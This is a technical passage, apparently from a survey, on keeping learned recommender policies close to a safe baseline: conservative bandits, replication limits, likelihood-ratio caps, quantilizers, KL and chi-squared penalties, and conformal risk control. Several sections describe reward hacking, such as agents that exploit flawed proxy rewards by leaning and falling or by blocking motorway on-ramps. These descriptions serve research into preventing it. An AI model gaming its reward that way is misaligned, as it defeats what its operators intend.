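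This guarantee does not limit lost reward to a fraction α. Suppose a page has two items, and users look at the first position 90% of the time and the second 50%. When they look at an item, they click A 60% of the time and B 10%. Putting A first gives 0.59 expected clicks, and putting B first gives 0.39. BubbleRank can still show B first during testing, which loses 34% of the reward.

The regret bound is proportional to K − 1 + 2V, where V is the number of wrongly ordered pairs in the starting list. For ten items (K = 10), ten wrongly ordered pairs make the bound about three times as large as it would be with a perfect starting order. Regret also rises if users rarely look at the lower positions, because an attractive item near the bottom must get clicks there before it can move up, and it moves only one place at a time.

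Li, Kveton and colleagues tested the algorithm using data from the search engine Yandex. They took 100 frequent queries with ten results each, fitted three models of how people click, and used them to simulate users. In the cascade model, users read from the top and stop at the first attractive result. In the dependent click model, they may continue after a click. In the position-based model, each position has a fixed probability of being seen. The table shows how many of the first 100 displayed lists, on average, broke BubbleRank's safety limit.

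| Algorithm | Cascade | Dependent click | Position-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| BubbleRank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CascadeKL-UCB | 24.1 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| BatchRank | 83.0 | 71.9 | 59.6 |
| TopRank | 83.6 | 71.5 | 57.0 |

The other three algorithms were not designed to meet this limit, and BatchRank and TopRank begin by shuffling the results. BubbleRank had lower regret than these two in the early steps because it started from a good list. After 5 million steps, its regret was higher than theirs.

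BubbleRank needs a lot of traffic. With the settings above, if one item in a pair gets 60% of the points, it needs about 6,200 visits that produce a point to settle the order. It also learns each query separately, without using features of the user. BubbleRank is therefore feasible for a popular search or a shared chart, but not for a list that differs for every listener.

The tested version only reorders items that the existing system already selected. Li, Kveton and colleagues describe an extension that tries a new item in the last position, but leave its evaluation for later work.

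### Choosing a set of items

Ten items can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, too many to treat each list as a separate option. *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits* (Zhang, Li and Liu, 2019) instead estimates the value of each item and calculates the reward of the whole set from those estimates. The company must know how item values combine into a reward, and a higher value for one item must never reduce the set's reward. The same calculation, applied to the lower bound for each item's value, then gives a lower bound for the set's reward.

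Suppose the music service shows three playlists, and the reward is 1 if the listener streams at least one. The baseline's playlists have independent streaming probabilities of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.05, so the page has an expected reward of

1 − 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.50.

If an untested playlist with a lower bound of 0 replaces the weakest one, the page still has a guaranteed reward of 1 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.475. This is above the floor of 0.45, so the service can try the new playlist without any budget. Showing several items therefore partly solves the problem with single recommendations, because the proven items can keep the guaranteed reward above the floor while the learner tests another.

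The calculation assumes that a bad third playlist does not make the listener leave or ignore the other two. The guarantee also covers only the page as a whole, so the third playlist can be terrible.

Zhang and colleagues apply their constraint to the running total over all pages, although the same lower bound could enforce a floor on each page. Their algorithm's regret is of order d² + d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Calculating a separate bound for each item is faster than searching for the worst weights for all items together, as CLUCB does, but gives a more pessimistic result.

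### When the service is unsure who is listening

All these checks depend on knowing the user's situation. A parent and a child may share an account, and the service may have only the probability that each is listening. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, study this problem with a running budget. For each item, their algorithm averages the features over the possible contexts, then runs CLUCB's check with the averages.

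A recommendation can meet the floor on average and still be poor for one of the possible listeners. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the parent is listening and a 30% chance that the child is. The parent would stream the jazz playlist 60% of the time and the child 10% of the time, so the average is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. If the service knew these figures exactly, the playlist would pass even under a stage-wise rule, although the child's expected reward is far below the floor. To protect both listeners, the service would have to check the playlist against the floor for each of them and reject it if either check failed.

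A running total has a related problem. The check covers the average over contexts that might have occurred, but the child may happen to listen more often than expected. Lin and colleagues state their constraint for the actual contexts, yet the check doesn't allow for such bad luck, so the true total could fall below the limit even if the confidence set contains the right weights.

The uncertainty also adds to regret. Lin and colleagues describe this added regret as constant, but one step of their analysis includes a term that grows with the number of trials m, 4√(2m ln(1/δ)). In the final bound, this term grows no faster than the ordinary regret from learning.

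The practical example is a system that recommends crops to farmers using weather forecasts. The test used data on 24 maize varieties from 22 locations, with the sixteenth-best variety as the baseline. The unconstrained learner given the true conditions had the lowest regret, followed by CLUCB with the same information and then the conservative learner given only the distribution. The gap between the first and last of these narrowed as the tolerance increased.

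## Limits on how far the learned policy departs from the baseline

Most of the checks described so far depend on estimates of reward. A limit on behaviour is instead based on the probabilities that the learned policy and the baseline assign to each item. The company's own software sets these probabilities, so the company can usually calculate them exactly, without a confidence set.

Such a limit applies to the whole policy, so a filter that receives only one candidate can't enforce it. If the learner picks jazz, the filter doesn't have the probability of that pick, which could be 0.01 or 0.5. The service has to build the limit into training or adjust the learner's probabilities before it draws a recommendation.

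### Replication rates in a voice assistant

In an early example from Amazon's Alexa group, *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, Kachuee and Lee (2022) studied the part of a voice assistant that decides which of thousands of "skills" should handle a request. The policy learns from measures of user satisfaction, and engineers regularly replace it with a new version trained on the current version's logs. An abrupt change could break requests that now work.

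Kachuee and Lee limit the replication rate, which for a given request is

replication rate = 1 − ½ × Σ |new probability − current probability|,

with the sum running over all possible choices. Suppose the music service's current policy shows the baseline's playlist with probability 0.955 and jazz with 0.005. A new policy that moves 0.1 of probability from the baseline's playlist to jazz has a replication rate of 90%. Under a limit of 99%, jazz could rise only to 0.015. The formula gives 100% for two identical policies, although independent draws from this one would match only about 91% of the time. A company that measures replication by comparing random draws will therefore get a lower figure.

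Each type of request, or domain, has its own permitted range of departure from the baseline policy. Training maximises an off-policy estimate of the new policy's reward, minus a penalty for each violation of a range. The penalty sizes are difficult to choose, and Kachuee and Lee compared three methods for setting them.

- **Quadratic** uses one fixed weight for every domain.
- **Minimax** keeps raising a domain's weight for as long as violations continue.
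- **Meta-gradient** makes a trial update, measures the violations on a separate batch of data, and adjusts the weights to reduce them. It can also lower a weight that is no longer useful.

The data were about 40 million logged decisions from 27 domains. The researchers tested three sets of limits. The first required at least 99% replication in every domain. The second required at least 99% for home automation, shopping and notifications, and at least 98% elsewhere. The third was the same as the second, except that replication had to stay within 80–95% for knowledge questions and 90–97% for music. The upper limits of those ranges force the policy to explore. The table shows each method's average reduction in violations across domains, compared with unconstrained training.

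| Method | 99% everywhere | Stricter for critical domains | With forced exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 64% | 50% | 28% |
| Minimax | 63% | 38% | 62% |
| Meta-gradient | 76% | 61% | 78% |

The unconstrained policy had an estimated reward of 89.45 on a normalised scale. With the meta-gradient method, the reward fell to 88.94 under the first two sets of limits and 88.41 under the third. The method left 22% to 39% of the violations, because a penalty in training discourages departures but does not rule them out.

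Kachuee and Lee then ran a live test against the production system. In each of two one-week phases, about 3 million customers got a new policy and 3 million kept the existing one. An older method, which randomly mixed a learner with a model that copied the current policy, had a 99% replication target. It reached 98.13% and did not significantly change the reward. The meta-gradient policy reached 99.11% and raised the reward by a statistically significant 0.19%. The two methods ran in different weeks, so the comparison is indirect, but the result fits the argument for including the limit in training. A learner trained to change only 1% of decisions can make those changes where the expected gain is large.

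These limits restrict only how much each version differs from the one before it, so small changes can add up. After 50 updates at 99% replication, the policy could differ from the original on half of its choices. To stay close to a fixed baseline, the company would have to measure every update against that baseline.

### Capping the likelihood ratio

A high replication rate gives little protection against rare harms. If the baseline causes a certain harm on 1 visit in 10,000, a policy with 99% replication could move one percentage point of probability to harmful items, which would raise the rate of harm to 101 visits in 10,000.

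A likelihood-ratio cap prevents such a large relative increase. The likelihood ratio of an item is the learned policy's probability of showing it divided by the baseline's probability. A cap of c requires this ratio to be at most c for every item in every context. The bound on harm takes two lines:

expected harm of the learned policy = Σ (learned probability × harm)
≤ Σ (c × baseline probability × harm) = c × expected harm of the baseline.

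The sums run over all contexts and items, with each context weighted by how often it occurs. With a cap of 20, a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 can rise to at most 20 in 10,000, or 1 in 500.

The company doesn't have to know which items are harmful, or even what the harm is. The proof assumes only that harm is never negative and that an item does the same amount of harm in a given context under either policy. The proof would fail, for example, if a playlist became harmful only after the baseline's logs ended.

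Jessica Taylor made a related argument in *Quantilizers* (2016) about AI systems whose stated goals leave out something their operators care about. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top part of some trusted distribution, according to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked. If a quantilizer picks from the top 10%, its expected cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution. Carey explains this bound in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). A quantilizer using the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does, so a cap of 20 on this ratio corresponds to q = 0.05.

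Suppose the music service's baseline shows jazz 0.5% of the time and its usual playlist 95.5%, and the learner ranks jazz first and the usual playlist second. The top 5% of the baseline's probability then consists of 0.5 percentage points of jazz and 4.5 of the usual playlist, so the quantilizer shows jazz on 10% of visits and the usual playlist on 90%. No other policy under the same cap has a higher predicted reward, because this one shows the highest-ranked item as often as the cap allows before it shows the next.

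### What a quantilizer does not protect against

The bound applies to total harm, not to harm minus benefit. Suppose the baseline shows two playlists equally often, one that helps children sleep (an effect of +1) and one that keeps them awake (−1), so its net effect is zero. Under a cap of 2, the learner could show only the second playlist, for a net effect of −1. The harm would double from 0.5 to 1, which the cap allows, but the benefit that had offset it would be gone. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, every strategy except copying the baseline exactly can do arbitrarily badly.

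Ratios also multiply over successive choices, so under a cap of 2, a sequence of ten recommendations can become about 1,000 times as likely as under the baseline. The cap still limits the harm from any single recommendation, but it protects much less against harm that depends on the whole sequence. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the baseline and a deliberately flawed reward. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the reward measured how far it leaned. An agent trained only on that reward leaned forwards and fell over. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better at the intended task than the reward-maximising agent. Compared with copying the human players, the quantilizer based on the top 1% of recordings did much better at hopping, but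 quantilizers did somewhat worse in a driving task and a pinball game.

Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the theoretical guarantee. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of recordings, 380 for pinball, so they only approximated the policy the theory describes. A recommender that stores its baseline's probabilities can apply the cap directly and avoid this source of error.

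### Why a KL limit is weaker for rare harms

Another common measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the choices that the learned policy makes:

KL = Σ learned probability × ln(learned probability / baseline probability).

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical. When developers train a language model on rewards predicted from human feedback, they often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to the original.

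To find the largest increase in harm that a KL limit permits, sort all recommendations into harmful and harmless. If the harmful share is q under the baseline and p under the learned policy, the divergence is at least

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With q = 0.0001 and p = 0.0063, the first term is 0.0261 and the second is −0.0062, so the total is 0.0199. A KL limit of 0.02 therefore allows the probability of harm to rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 63 in 10,000. This worst case can occur if the learner makes every harmful item 63 times as likely and reduces the probabilities of all harmless items by the same proportion.

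The limit restricts common choices much more tightly. If the baseline makes a choice on half of visits, the same limit of 0.02 lets the learner make it on at most about 60%. To hold the rare harm to 20 in 10,000, the company would have to lower the KL limit to about 0.004, which would let the common choice rise only to about 54.5%.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends the chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead. It averages the likelihood ratio itself, minus 1, over the learned policy's choices. When an item becomes ten times as likely relative to the baseline, its ratio grows tenfold but the logarithm of that ratio rises by only 2.3, so the χ² divergence counts large ratios much more heavily. The table shows the highest frequencies each kind of limit permits.

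| Limit | A harm that the baseline causes on 1 visit in 10,000 | A choice that the baseline makes on half of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Replication rate of at least 99% | 101 in 10,000 | 51% |
| KL divergence of at most 0.02 | 63 in 10,000 | 60% |
| χ² divergence of at most 0.04 | 21 in 10,000 | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of at most 20 | 20 in 10,000 | 100% |

The χ² limit gives the learner as much freedom over the common choice as the KL limit does, but allows a third as much harm. The likelihood-ratio cap does even better in this comparison, if the baseline shows every item the learner might need.

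### Closeness as protection against a flawed reward

Limiting how far the learner departs from the baseline can also protect a company when the measured reward only roughly reflects what the company wants. Laidlaw and colleagues call the measured reward a proxy and assume that it correlates with the true reward on the choices the baseline makes. For the music service, the proxy might be streams and the true reward listeners' satisfaction. The correlation can break down when the learner makes choices that the baseline rarely makes. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline.

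They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. With r for the correlation, and both gains measured in standard deviations under the baseline,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the learned policy improves the proxy by 0.5 standard deviations. If its χ² divergence from the baseline is 0.36, the true gain is at least 0.175. The guaranteed gain falls to zero when the divergence reaches 0.69, and beyond that the bound no longer rules out reward hacking.

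Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation:

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

In the same example, this guarantees a gain of 0.20 instead of 0.175. Both formulas reach zero at the same divergence, so they guarantee that the same policies are no worse than the baseline.

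Both formulas require a value for r, which the company can't calculate from streams alone. It could estimate r by asking a sample of listeners how satisfied they were with the baseline's recommendations and comparing their answers with what they streamed. Choosing how strict to make the limit on behaviour this way therefore requires an estimate of reward, even though applying the limit doesn't.

### Experiments with divergence penalties

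Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on KL and χ² divergence in five simulated environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was lower total commuting time. A learner with no penalty blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved faster while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The penalties applied either to the choice of action in each situation or to the overall frequency of situations and actions. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

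| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
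| χ² on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |

Every learner without a penalty did much worse than the baseline. The difference between the two ways of applying the penalty was largest for glucose control, where slightly smaller insulin doses gradually took simulated patients far outside the healthy range. The two ways are equivalent for a recommender whose choices do not affect later visits, as they were for the language model, so the language-model test is the closest to the music service. In that test, χ² had only a small advantage over KL, less than the variation between the KL runs.

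These figures are also optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gives each method the highest true reward. A company that doesn't observe the true reward can't choose the strength this way.

Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this by selecting settings according to the worst-case reward. Their policies, trained against the worst case, had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² method. This is partly expected, since training and testing used the same measure. Their policies also remained competitive with the χ² method on the true reward.

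They also found that policies trained with the older method still took some actions that the baseline never takes, even though the theoretical penalty for these is infinite. The method estimates likelihood ratios with a neural network, and the original version trained that network too little. More training greatly reduced the problem. The music service can calculate both probabilities in each ratio directly, unless its baseline is a system whose probabilities it never recorded.

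### Rewards with extreme values

A small KL divergence may give no protection if the reward can take extreme values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially. A policy can then reach any average reward, however high, while its KL divergence from the baseline stays arbitrarily close to zero, possibly with no increase in true benefit.

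Suppose the music service rewards minutes of listening, and the chance that a session lasts more than t minutes is about 1/t² under the baseline. Sessions longer than t then last 2t minutes on average, so a learner that produces them with probability 1/t adds about two minutes to the overall average. Its KL divergence from the baseline is about 0.006 for t = 1,000 and about 0.00001 for t = 1,000,000. The extra minutes might come from apps left playing in empty rooms. If the chance of a long session instead fell as e^(−t), the KL divergence would stay close to 1 however large t was, and a KL limit would work.

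A likelihood-ratio cap avoids the problem because it keeps the average to at most c times the baseline's, whatever the shape of the tail. The company could also bound the reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that this prevents this kind of failure, so a recommender that counts each stream as 0 or 1 is safe from it, though it can still favour streams that listeners later regret.

Tests for heavy tails in two models that score chatbot output found mostly light-tailed scores, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for text with unusually high scores also found little to exploit. A policy that produced the best example 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, but its average score would rise by only two or three hundredths. These results are reassuring for those two models but provide little evidence about listening time or spending, where a few users can account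 for much of the total.

### Items that the baseline never shows

A likelihood-ratio cap forbids any item that the baseline never shows, since c times zero is zero, and KL and χ² limits forbid such items too. If the baseline always picks one playlist for each listener, a learner under any of these three limits can only copy it. Under a replication limit, the learner can use its 1% for anything in the catalogue.

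Carey proves that a strategy can have unlimited hidden losses if it takes actions the baseline never takes, which is the reason for the ban. But a recommender that can never add anything new isn't very useful, so the company needs a way to extend the baseline.

One option is a partly random baseline, like the one that draws from ten playlists on 5% of visits. Each of the ten has a probability of at least 0.005, so a cap of 20 lets the learner show any one of them on 10% of visits. With 100,000 playlists, the random visits would give each a probability of only 0.0000005, and under the same cap the learner could show a promising one on 1 visit in 100,000. A large service would therefore have to draw up a shortlist first.

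Random choices may also be more harmful than the baseline's usual ones. Suppose the usual recommendations cause harm on 1 visit in 10,000 and the random ones on 1 in 100. With 5% random visits, the baseline's overall harm rate is about 6 in 10,000. A cap of 20 allows a rate of up to about 119 in 10,000, compared with 20 in 10,000 without the random visits. The company should therefore screen new items before adding them to the random selection, and calculate the bound from the harm rate of the baseline with random choices included.

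### Preserved faults

A learned policy that stays close to the baseline also keeps some of its faults, such as the 90-day rule showing explicit playlists to children. If the rule shows one on 5% of children's visits, the learned policy must still show one on at least 4% under a replication limit of 99%, and on at least 1.3% under a KL limit of 0.02.

A likelihood-ratio cap sets only an upper limit for each item, so under a cap of 20 the learner could stop showing the playlist. But maximising streams would not lead it to do so if children stream the playlist often. The company would have to add a separate rule against such playlists, or correct the baseline before using it as a standard.

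Replacing the baseline after each update, as the voice assistant does, would allow gradual correction but would also let harm grow. With a cap of 20 on each update, two updates permit a total ratio of 400, which could raise the probability of a harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25.

### Lost improvements from harmless changes

Most changes to a playlist or a product page are probably harmless, but a limit on departure from the baseline restricts them as much as dangerous ones. Suppose evening listeners who like jazz account for 10% of visits, and showing them jazz every time would bring in 10 extra streams per 1,000 visits. If the 99% replication limit applies to every context, the learner can raise the probability of showing jazz to each of these listeners by only one percentage point, which brings in 0.1 extra streams. If the limit applies to the average over all visits, the learner can concentrate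 its changes on these listeners and gain 1 stream, but it could also concentrate harmful changes on one group.

A likelihood-ratio cap has a similar drawback when the baseline rarely shows the better item. If the baseline shows jazz with probability 0.005, the learner needs a cap of 200 to show it on every suitable visit. Such a cap would also let the probability of a harm rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50.

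Kachuee and Lee set different limits for different domains, so that mistakes in shopping or home automation stay rare while the policy can change more freely in music. They acknowledge that defining the domains and choosing the limits can be difficult. Their live test shows that a policy can improve with a replication rate above 99%, but it had no unconstrained group, so it can't show how much improvement the limit prevented.

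A likelihood-ratio cap is easiest to justify when the company can't predict what might go wrong, because the cap covers even harms that nobody has thought to measure. For a known harm, such as explicit lyrics on a child's account, the company can instead restrict the items likely to cause it, without limiting how the learner chooses between jazz and pop.

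## Limits on predicted harm

When the company can name a harm and record when it occurs, the filter can check for it directly. A model estimates the probability that a candidate will cause the harm, and the filter blocks the candidate if this harm score is too high. For example, the music service could train a model on past visits to predict whether a listener will press a "don't recommend this" button. The risk budget, written ε, is the largest probability or average amount of harm that the company accepts.

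With a budget of 5%, the obvious threshold is a score of 0.05. If the scores were accurate, this would be stricter than necessary, because most of the candidates that passed would score well below 0.05. But a model usually fits the visits it learned from better than new ones, so its scores may be too low. Selection adds to the error because the learner proposes items with a high predicted reward and the filter passes those with a low predicted harm, so the items that reach listeners tend to be ones whose harm the model underestimates. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias when a company estimates the risk of many policies and picks the boldest one that looks safe. The company will favour policies whose risk it has underestimated.

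The company should therefore calibrate the threshold on held-out outcomes, the recorded results of visits that the model did not learn from. It counts the harms that each possible threshold would have allowed. This count will miss harms that take months to appear.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 held-out candidates caused harm. One threshold would have blocked 80 of them, along with 500 harmless candidates, and let the other 20 harmful ones through. Each false block loses the difference in reward between the candidate and the fallback, so at 0.1 streams each, the 500 false blocks lose 50 streams. A stricter threshold might block 95 of the harmful candidates but also 2,000 harmless ones, losing 200 streams. That is a loss of about 0.6 streams for each of the first 80 harms avoided and 10 streams for each of the next 15. Most blocked candidates are harmless at either threshold because harm is rare.

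### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing the threshold with a guarantee. Given n held-out cases, each with a harm between 0 and 1, the company uses the least strict threshold for which

(total harm in the n cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The extra 1 counts the next visit as if it were certain to cause harm. The expected harm on that visit is then at most ε, provided that each of the n + 1 visits was equally likely to come last and that a stricter threshold never increases the harm on any visit. The strictest threshold must also be safe, for example because it blocks everything.

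To see why this works, suppose the company already knew the result of the next visit and chose the least strict threshold with an average harm of at most ε over all n + 1 cases. Each case is equally likely to be the next visit, so the expected harm on that visit would be at most ε. The company actually chooses its threshold by assuming that the next visit will cause the most harm possible. That threshold is at least as strict as the imagined one, so it allows no more harm.

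The guarantee holds even if the harm model is poor, though a poor model causes more false blocks. A small harm budget requires a lot of data. To certify a limit of 1 in 1,000, the company needs at least 999 cases, and with exactly 999, no harm may get through in any of them.

### Correcting a harmful baseline

The baseline may itself exceed the risk budget. For example, the 90-day rule might do so when it recommends explicit playlists to children. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct such a policy while changing as few of its decisions as possible. An outcome counts as a violation if its loss reaches a cutoff that the user sets.

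Joshi and colleagues' score is the estimated probability of a violation under the baseline's action, minus the same probability under a safer fallback. If the baseline's playlist has a 12% risk and the fallback a 2% risk, the score is 0.10. If both have a 12% risk, the score is 0, because switching would not reduce the risk. They prove that if the probabilities are the true ones and the fallback is the safest available, switching wherever the score is high enough meets the budget with the fewest changes.

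In practice, the company estimates the probabilities from one set of data and uses another to choose the threshold.

1. It calculates the score for each held-out case.
2. It tries each score as a threshold, switches the cases that reach it, and counts the remaining violations.
3. It keeps the thresholds for which (violations + 1)/(n + 1) is at most ε.
4. It uses the highest of these, which changes the fewest decisions.

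Suppose the music service has 999 held-out visits by children, and its baseline recommended explicit lyrics on 80 of them. The budget is 5%, and the fallback is a playlist that editors have checked, so it never causes a violation. Since (49 + 1)/1,000 = 0.05, at most 49 violations may remain, and switching to the fallback must remove at least 31.

The number of visits the service has to switch depends on how well the score identifies violations. With a perfect score, the service would switch only 31 visits, all of them violations, and leave the other 968 alone. If the 100 highest-scoring visits include 31 violations, it switches those 100, about 10% of visits. If it chose visits at random, it would have to switch about 387 to include 31 violations.

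If the fallback never causes a violation, the expected risk on the next visit is at most ε, again assuming that visit resembles the held-out ones. The service also needs only the baseline's log, because every visit switched to the fallback counts as harmless. If the fallback could cause violations, the service would also need the fallback's results, which that log does not contain.

An imperfect fallback also weakens the guarantee. Switching to it sometimes replaces a harmless action with a harmful one, so lowering the threshold can increase the number of violations as well as reduce it. Joshi and colleagues prove that for large n, the risk exceeds ε by at most a constant times log n/n. The bound is this small because adding or removing one case moves the threshold past only about log n other cases on average. The proof assumes that the cases are independent, that the fallback's overall risk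 is below ε, and that the score is informative enough for switching to reduce the true risk on average at every score level.

### What a tighter budget cost in two tests

None of the tests by Joshi and colleagues involves a recommender. One uses chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses, and the available actions are no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. Additional testing never causes a violation because its largest loss is 6, below the cutoff of 7. The baseline's violation rate was 4%, so a 5% budget required no changes. With a 2% budget, the method changed the action in 6% of cases, and the average loss rose from 0.53 to 0.63. Sending everyone for additional testing would have raised it to 3.42.

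In another version, the cutoff was 4 and no action was completely safe. The baseline used a more cautious setting and had a violation rate of 18%. The method met a 10% violation budget by switching 9% of cases, and the average loss fell from 1.23 to 0.81. Here, the harm limit also made the decisions more useful, because the baseline was performing badly on the switched cases. Random switching had to change 22% of cases to meet the same budget, and the average loss was 1.07.

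The other test sends multiple-choice questions either to a small language model or to a larger one that reasons at length. A wrong answer counts as a violation, and the computing power used is measured in trillions of operations per question.

| Largest permitted error rate (ε) | Questions sent to the larger model | Computing cost | Questions sent, choosing at random | Computing cost, choosing at random |
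|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 25% | 57 | 36% | 69 |
| 30% | 48% | 93 | 63% | 115 |
| 25% | 78% | 138 | 91% | 158 |

Tightening the budget from 35% to 30% adds 36 trillion operations per question, and tightening it to 25% adds another 46 trillion. The larger model's own error rate is 23.4%, so at a budget of 25% the method can safely leave few questions to the small model. A recommender would similarly have to use its fallback more as its risk budget approached the fallback's own rate of harm.

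### Unwanted videos

In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) apply conformal risk control to a recommender. They use data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform where users can report a video or press "do not recommend". They measure harm as the share of videos in a list of 20 that the user flags in either way.

Only about 29% of users flagged anything in the month of data, and 60% of those users flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the videos they saw. Flagged and unflagged videos had similar viewing patterns, so a learner that maximises watch time would not necessarily avoid unwanted videos.

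The method treats a high score from an existing recommendation model as a sign of safety, so it does not require a separate harm model. It calibrates a threshold on held-out data and removes every video that scores below it. A second model then ranks the remaining videos by predicted watch time.

Removing videos can leave the list short. If an unwanted video has the highest score, no threshold can remove it without emptying the list. Removing videos can also increase the unwanted share. Suppose that a list of four has one unwanted video, which has the highest score. The unwanted share is 25%, and a threshold that removes the other three videos raises it to 100%. Conformal risk control requires that removing videos never increase this share, and De Toni and colleagues incorrectly claim that it can't. They mention a repair, which is to assign each threshold the highest harm found at any stricter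 threshold.

Prinster and colleagues reduce the drawbacks of this repair by applying it to the average over all cases instead of to each case separately. Their guarantee has an extra term that depends on how smoothly the harm changes with the threshold and how much one case can move the threshold. They tested the method on a chatbot's medical answers, removing doubtful claims to limit the share of false claims among those that remained. That share stayed within the target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

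To keep the list full, De Toni and colleagues replace removed videos with ones the user has seen and not flagged. This is not completely safe, because about 0.11% of repeated videos drew a flag only on the second viewing. Users had skipped most of these the first time, so the method also requires the user to have watched more than a set share of the replacement's length.

The test used more than 3 million interactions between 5,657 users and 117,695 videos. The method missed its target when any previously seen, unflagged video could serve as a replacement, but met it when replacements also needed some watch time on the first viewing. Requiring users to have watched at least half of the video, or all of it, left fewer replacements and so shortened the lists.

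As the target became stricter, removing videos without replacing them sharply reduced ranking quality. Replacing them preserved more of that quality, but both methods left out relevant new videos. At a target of zero, the method had to remove or replace every video. The paper uses the same symbol for the permitted share of unwanted videos and for the desired reduction, so it is unclear how many unwanted videos users would still see.

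Users who flagged often had a disproportionate effect on the single threshold applied to everyone, so users who rarely flagged anything lost more videos than necessary. De Toni and colleagues suggest calibrating a separate threshold for each user who has enough data. Replacement also limits what a recommender can learn, because a slot that repeats an old video provides no evidence about new ones. De Toni and colleagues did not measure this effect.

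### When the learner changes its own data

Calibration assumes that new visits resemble the held-out ones. This is reasonable for a fixed recommender, but a learning recommender shows different items after each update. If it starts to recommend playlists that were rare in the held-out data, the harms counted in that data no longer represent what listeners see.

The learner also uses the data to decide what to change. Suppose that ten new playlists each have a 5% chance of being flagged every time they are shown, and the service shows each one 20 times. A given playlist has about a 36% chance of getting no flags, so the chance that at least one of the ten gets none is about 99%. A learner that moves to the playlist with the fewest flags will almost always pick one with no flags, but that playlist's true risk is still 5% per showing.

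Past results shape the policy, and the policy determines which data come next. Researchers call this feedback covariate shift. The company can still calculate exactly how often each policy would show an item.

### Using a safe policy to decide how bold to be

Prinster and colleagues use this knowledge to set a limit on departure from the baseline. The company needs a safe policy, meaning one whose true risk is at most ε, and a record of the harm that occurred under it. This could be the baseline, if its harm is acceptable. For each item, the deployed policy uses the smaller of

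the learner's probability and β × the safe policy's probability,

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The smallest useful β reproduces the safe policy, and a large β gives the learner's own policy. Because of the rescaling, an item can end up more than β times as likely as under the safe policy.

Suppose the safe policy shows familiar playlists on 90% of visits and unfamiliar ones on 10%, and the learner's proposed policy would reverse these shares. Listeners flag 1% of familiar playlists and 10% of unfamiliar ones.

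| β | Share of unfamiliar playlists | Share of visits with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (safe policy) | 10% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 9 (learner's policy) | 90% | 9.1% |

With a budget of 5%, the best β is 0.8. A budget of 3% would halve the share of unfamiliar playlists to 22%. If unfamiliar playlists earned 0.1 more streams per visit than familiar ones, the tighter budget would reduce streams by about 22 per 1,000 visits.

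The company doesn't know the true rates, so it estimates the risk for each β by off-policy evaluation on the safe policy's log, weighting each visit by the item's likelihood ratio. It then adds an imaginary next visit with the largest weight and maximum harm. Suppose the log contains 900 familiar playlists with 9 flags and 100 unfamiliar ones with 10 flags. The estimated risk is 4.3% for β = 0.5 and 5.4% for β = 0.8. The largest β that passes is about 0.67, which allows unfamiliar playlists on 40% of visits. With a larger log, the imaginary visit would affect the estimate less, and the allowed share would be closer to 44%.

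The search tries values of β from smallest to largest and stops at the first one that fails. This rule excludes a bolder policy that might pass by luck after a more cautious one has failed.

A filter can apply the result if it has both policies' probabilities for the candidate. In the example with β = 0.67, it would accept every familiar candidate but only about 7% of unfamiliar ones. The learner would draw again after each rejection. The company can change the risk budget without retraining the learner, although a strict budget may require many draws.

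The guarantee covers average risk, with some slack. If the maximum harm is 1 and ε is below one half, the expected harm is at most

ε + (1 − ε) × s,

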